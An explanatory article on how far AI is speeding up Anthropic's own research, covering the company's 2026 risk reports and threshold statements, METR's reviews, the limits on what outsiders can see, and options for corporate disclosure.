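In its next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to a blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

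METR also read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

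METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

On 2 November, Anthropic wrote in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it might soon meet the threshold. It had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold and was still evaluating the data (杨, 2026, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*). METR published its findings on 5 November, and a day later Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in another amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

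All these statements are compatible with a speed-up of about two and a wide margin of error. The table shows how likely the true speed-up is to be above two, assuming a 95 per cent chance that it is within a factor of 1.5 of the best estimate.

| Best estimate | Verdict if the company uses only the best estimate | Chance that the true speed-up is above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Not met | 8% |
| 1.9 | Not met | 40% |
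| 1.97 | Not met | 47% |
| 2.1 | Met | 59% |
| 2.5 | Met | 86% |

A rise from 1.5 to 1.97 makes it almost six times as likely that the company has crossed the threshold, but the verdict changes only with the further rise to 2.1, which adds just 12 percentage points to the chance.

A company would do better to publish its estimate with a range and base its precautions on the chance that it has crossed the threshold. If failing to notice a crossing would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, precautions make sense once that chance passes 10 per cent. In this example, that happens at a best estimate of only about 1.5. A sharp threshold is still useful because it forces a company to take a public position, which Anthropic might otherwise never have done.

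The 10 November announcement is weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion than it sounds. The word "expect" in the policy lets Anthropic act early, which is sensible for a warning system. But outsiders can't check an expectation until the future models exist, and Anthropic had told investors a week earlier that it might soon meet the threshold.

### What outsiders can't see

Someone outside Anthropic would need scores for the company's unreleased models to check the figure of 1.97. METR had these scores and the date each model became available to most employees. That date is the best substitute for a release date when a model never goes on sale.

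In 2025, most researchers who spoke to Transformer thought companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of their public models. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, said of stronger hidden models, "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." Tom Davidson of Forethought expected the gap to widen once internal AI did most of the research, because a company would then have more reason to keep its best model from rivals.

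Longer delays before release could hide an acceleration completely. Suppose a company's internal models have been improving by 12 points a year, and it releases them after one month. The pace then doubles to 24 points a year, but over the next 12 months the delay grows to six months. At the end of that year, the company's public models are only as good as its internal models were six months earlier. The public models have improved by 13 points over the year, so the public record shows almost the same pace as before.

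Outsiders also rarely see how much compute a company uses for research, so they can't properly apply the second condition of Anthropic's rule, which excludes acceleration caused by extra compute.

Failed projects are just as hard to see. Suppose a company's agents lead 40 research projects in one year and 4 succeed, then lead 400 the next year and 8 succeed. If the company announces only the successes, outsiders will see twice as many results without learning that the success rate fell from 10 to 2 per cent, which could be a sign that the easy ideas are running out.

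Even a reviewer with good access may report late. METR published its review 16 weeks after the mid-July date it covered. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it made progress in those 16 weeks that would previously have taken over seven months.

The terms of access also vary. METR's review of another part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing from the review. For the November assessment, METR had far more data and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern Anthropic, has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August report when Mowshowitz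 wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Why more data may not end the argument

Even with complete data, the two sides might still disagree. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on automated AI research with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views mostly fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier.

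Each camp can explain away evidence that seems to favour the other. At the time of the workshop, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress can take that as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can blame poor software tools that people will soon improve. If AI then automates more research tasks, the fast camp will see a feedback loop getting stronger. The slow camp can reply that these tasks were the easiest to describe and check, so AI is only getting to the next obstacle sooner.

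Hedged forecasts make the evidence weaker. Suppose the fast camp gives an 80 per cent chance that agents will choose good experiments unaided within a year, and the slow camp gives 20 per cent. If the agents succeed, that should multiply the odds in favour of the fast camp's view by four. If both camps hedge until their forecasts are 55 and 45 per cent, the same success multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. Having both camps write down their forecasts in advance would make it harder to hedge afterwards.

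Data can show whether doubling times have been getting shorter so far, but Toner and colleagues are probably right that it can't settle how far an acceleration will go. METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic, for instance, but one could still appear later. The two camps could therefore agree on the trend so far and disagree about the following year.

### What companies could disclose

The workshop's participants wanted companies to collect and share more information despite these difficulties. The table lists some of the signs they proposed, with possible reasons for caution.

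| Sign inside a company | What it could show | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods improve faster, for example by the growth in compute multipliers | Research is producing results sooner | More compute for experiments |
| The gap between internal and public models widens | Public tests understate the company's progress | Safety delays, or models that cost too much to sell |
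| AI-designed experiments get a larger share of research compute | Managers trust AI's research judgement | Misplaced trust |
| AI would deserve to be first author of more improvements | AI is supplying ideas as well as labour | A more generous view of who deserves credit |
| The company replaces junior engineers with research scientists | It expects AI to take over engineering first | Ordinary cost-cutting |
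| People keep moving to new kinds of research task | Research still needs people | Managers who are slow to delegate |

Toner and colleagues rate two signs as especially valuable and easy to collect: measurements of how fast training methods are improving, and researchers' impressions. The measurements deserve more weight, because METR's 2025 trial found that developers can feel faster while working more slowly. Impressions are probably more useful for learning which jobs AI still can't do than for estimating a speed-up.

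Companies already publish some of this information, but they choose what to share. Toner and colleagues explain that companies have little incentive to collect the data, may consider it commercially sensitive, and may prefer figures that attract investors. For instance, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October filing as Anthropic telling investors that its business would lose to rivals without recursive self-improvement. Evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is therefore both a safety warning and a way to attract investors.

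Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster, and this concern has some merit. A rival that learned which training method had brought the largest gains could copy it, and the extra speed would add to the danger that the threshold is meant to limit. But some figures would help rivals much less. If Anthropic disclosed that its research compute was 1.5 times the old trend, outsiders could begin to judge the cause of its acceleration. Rivals would learn nothing about how to train a better model, though they might respond by moving more of their own chips to research.

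Publishing such figures a few months late would make them less useful to competitors, but also less useful as a warning. A better compromise may be the two-tier system that Toner and colleagues describe, in which a government agency gets the sensitive details and the public gets a more general account. Under strict legal requirements, company lawyers might stop staff from sharing information informally, and companies might have to keep reporting indicators that no longer matter.

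Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. Another option is to show the same evidence to a second team of evaluators and publish only their estimates. METR's own staff were not unanimous, so if a separate team agreed, the public would learn a good deal without seeing any methods. Whistleblowers could help in extreme cases, but most legal protections cover reports of illegal conduct, and a company that hid a rapid acceleration might not be breaking any law.

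### Four questions for any published figure

Short accounts of a figure often leave out what a reader needs to judge it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. METR's estimate was much less certain than this summary suggests, and it covered only well-specified tasks. The table applies four questions to METR's estimate and to Anthropic's figure for work led by AI.

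| Question | Anthropic's pace has doubled | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Who measured it? | METR, using Anthropic's data | Anthropic, with Claude as the rater |
| On which models? | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | The models that staff were using in August 2026 |
| What is the baseline? | Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | Less than 1% in February 2026 |
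| Could a change in use move it? | Not directly, because the main measure is benchmark scores | Yes, if managers let the same agents work with less supervision |
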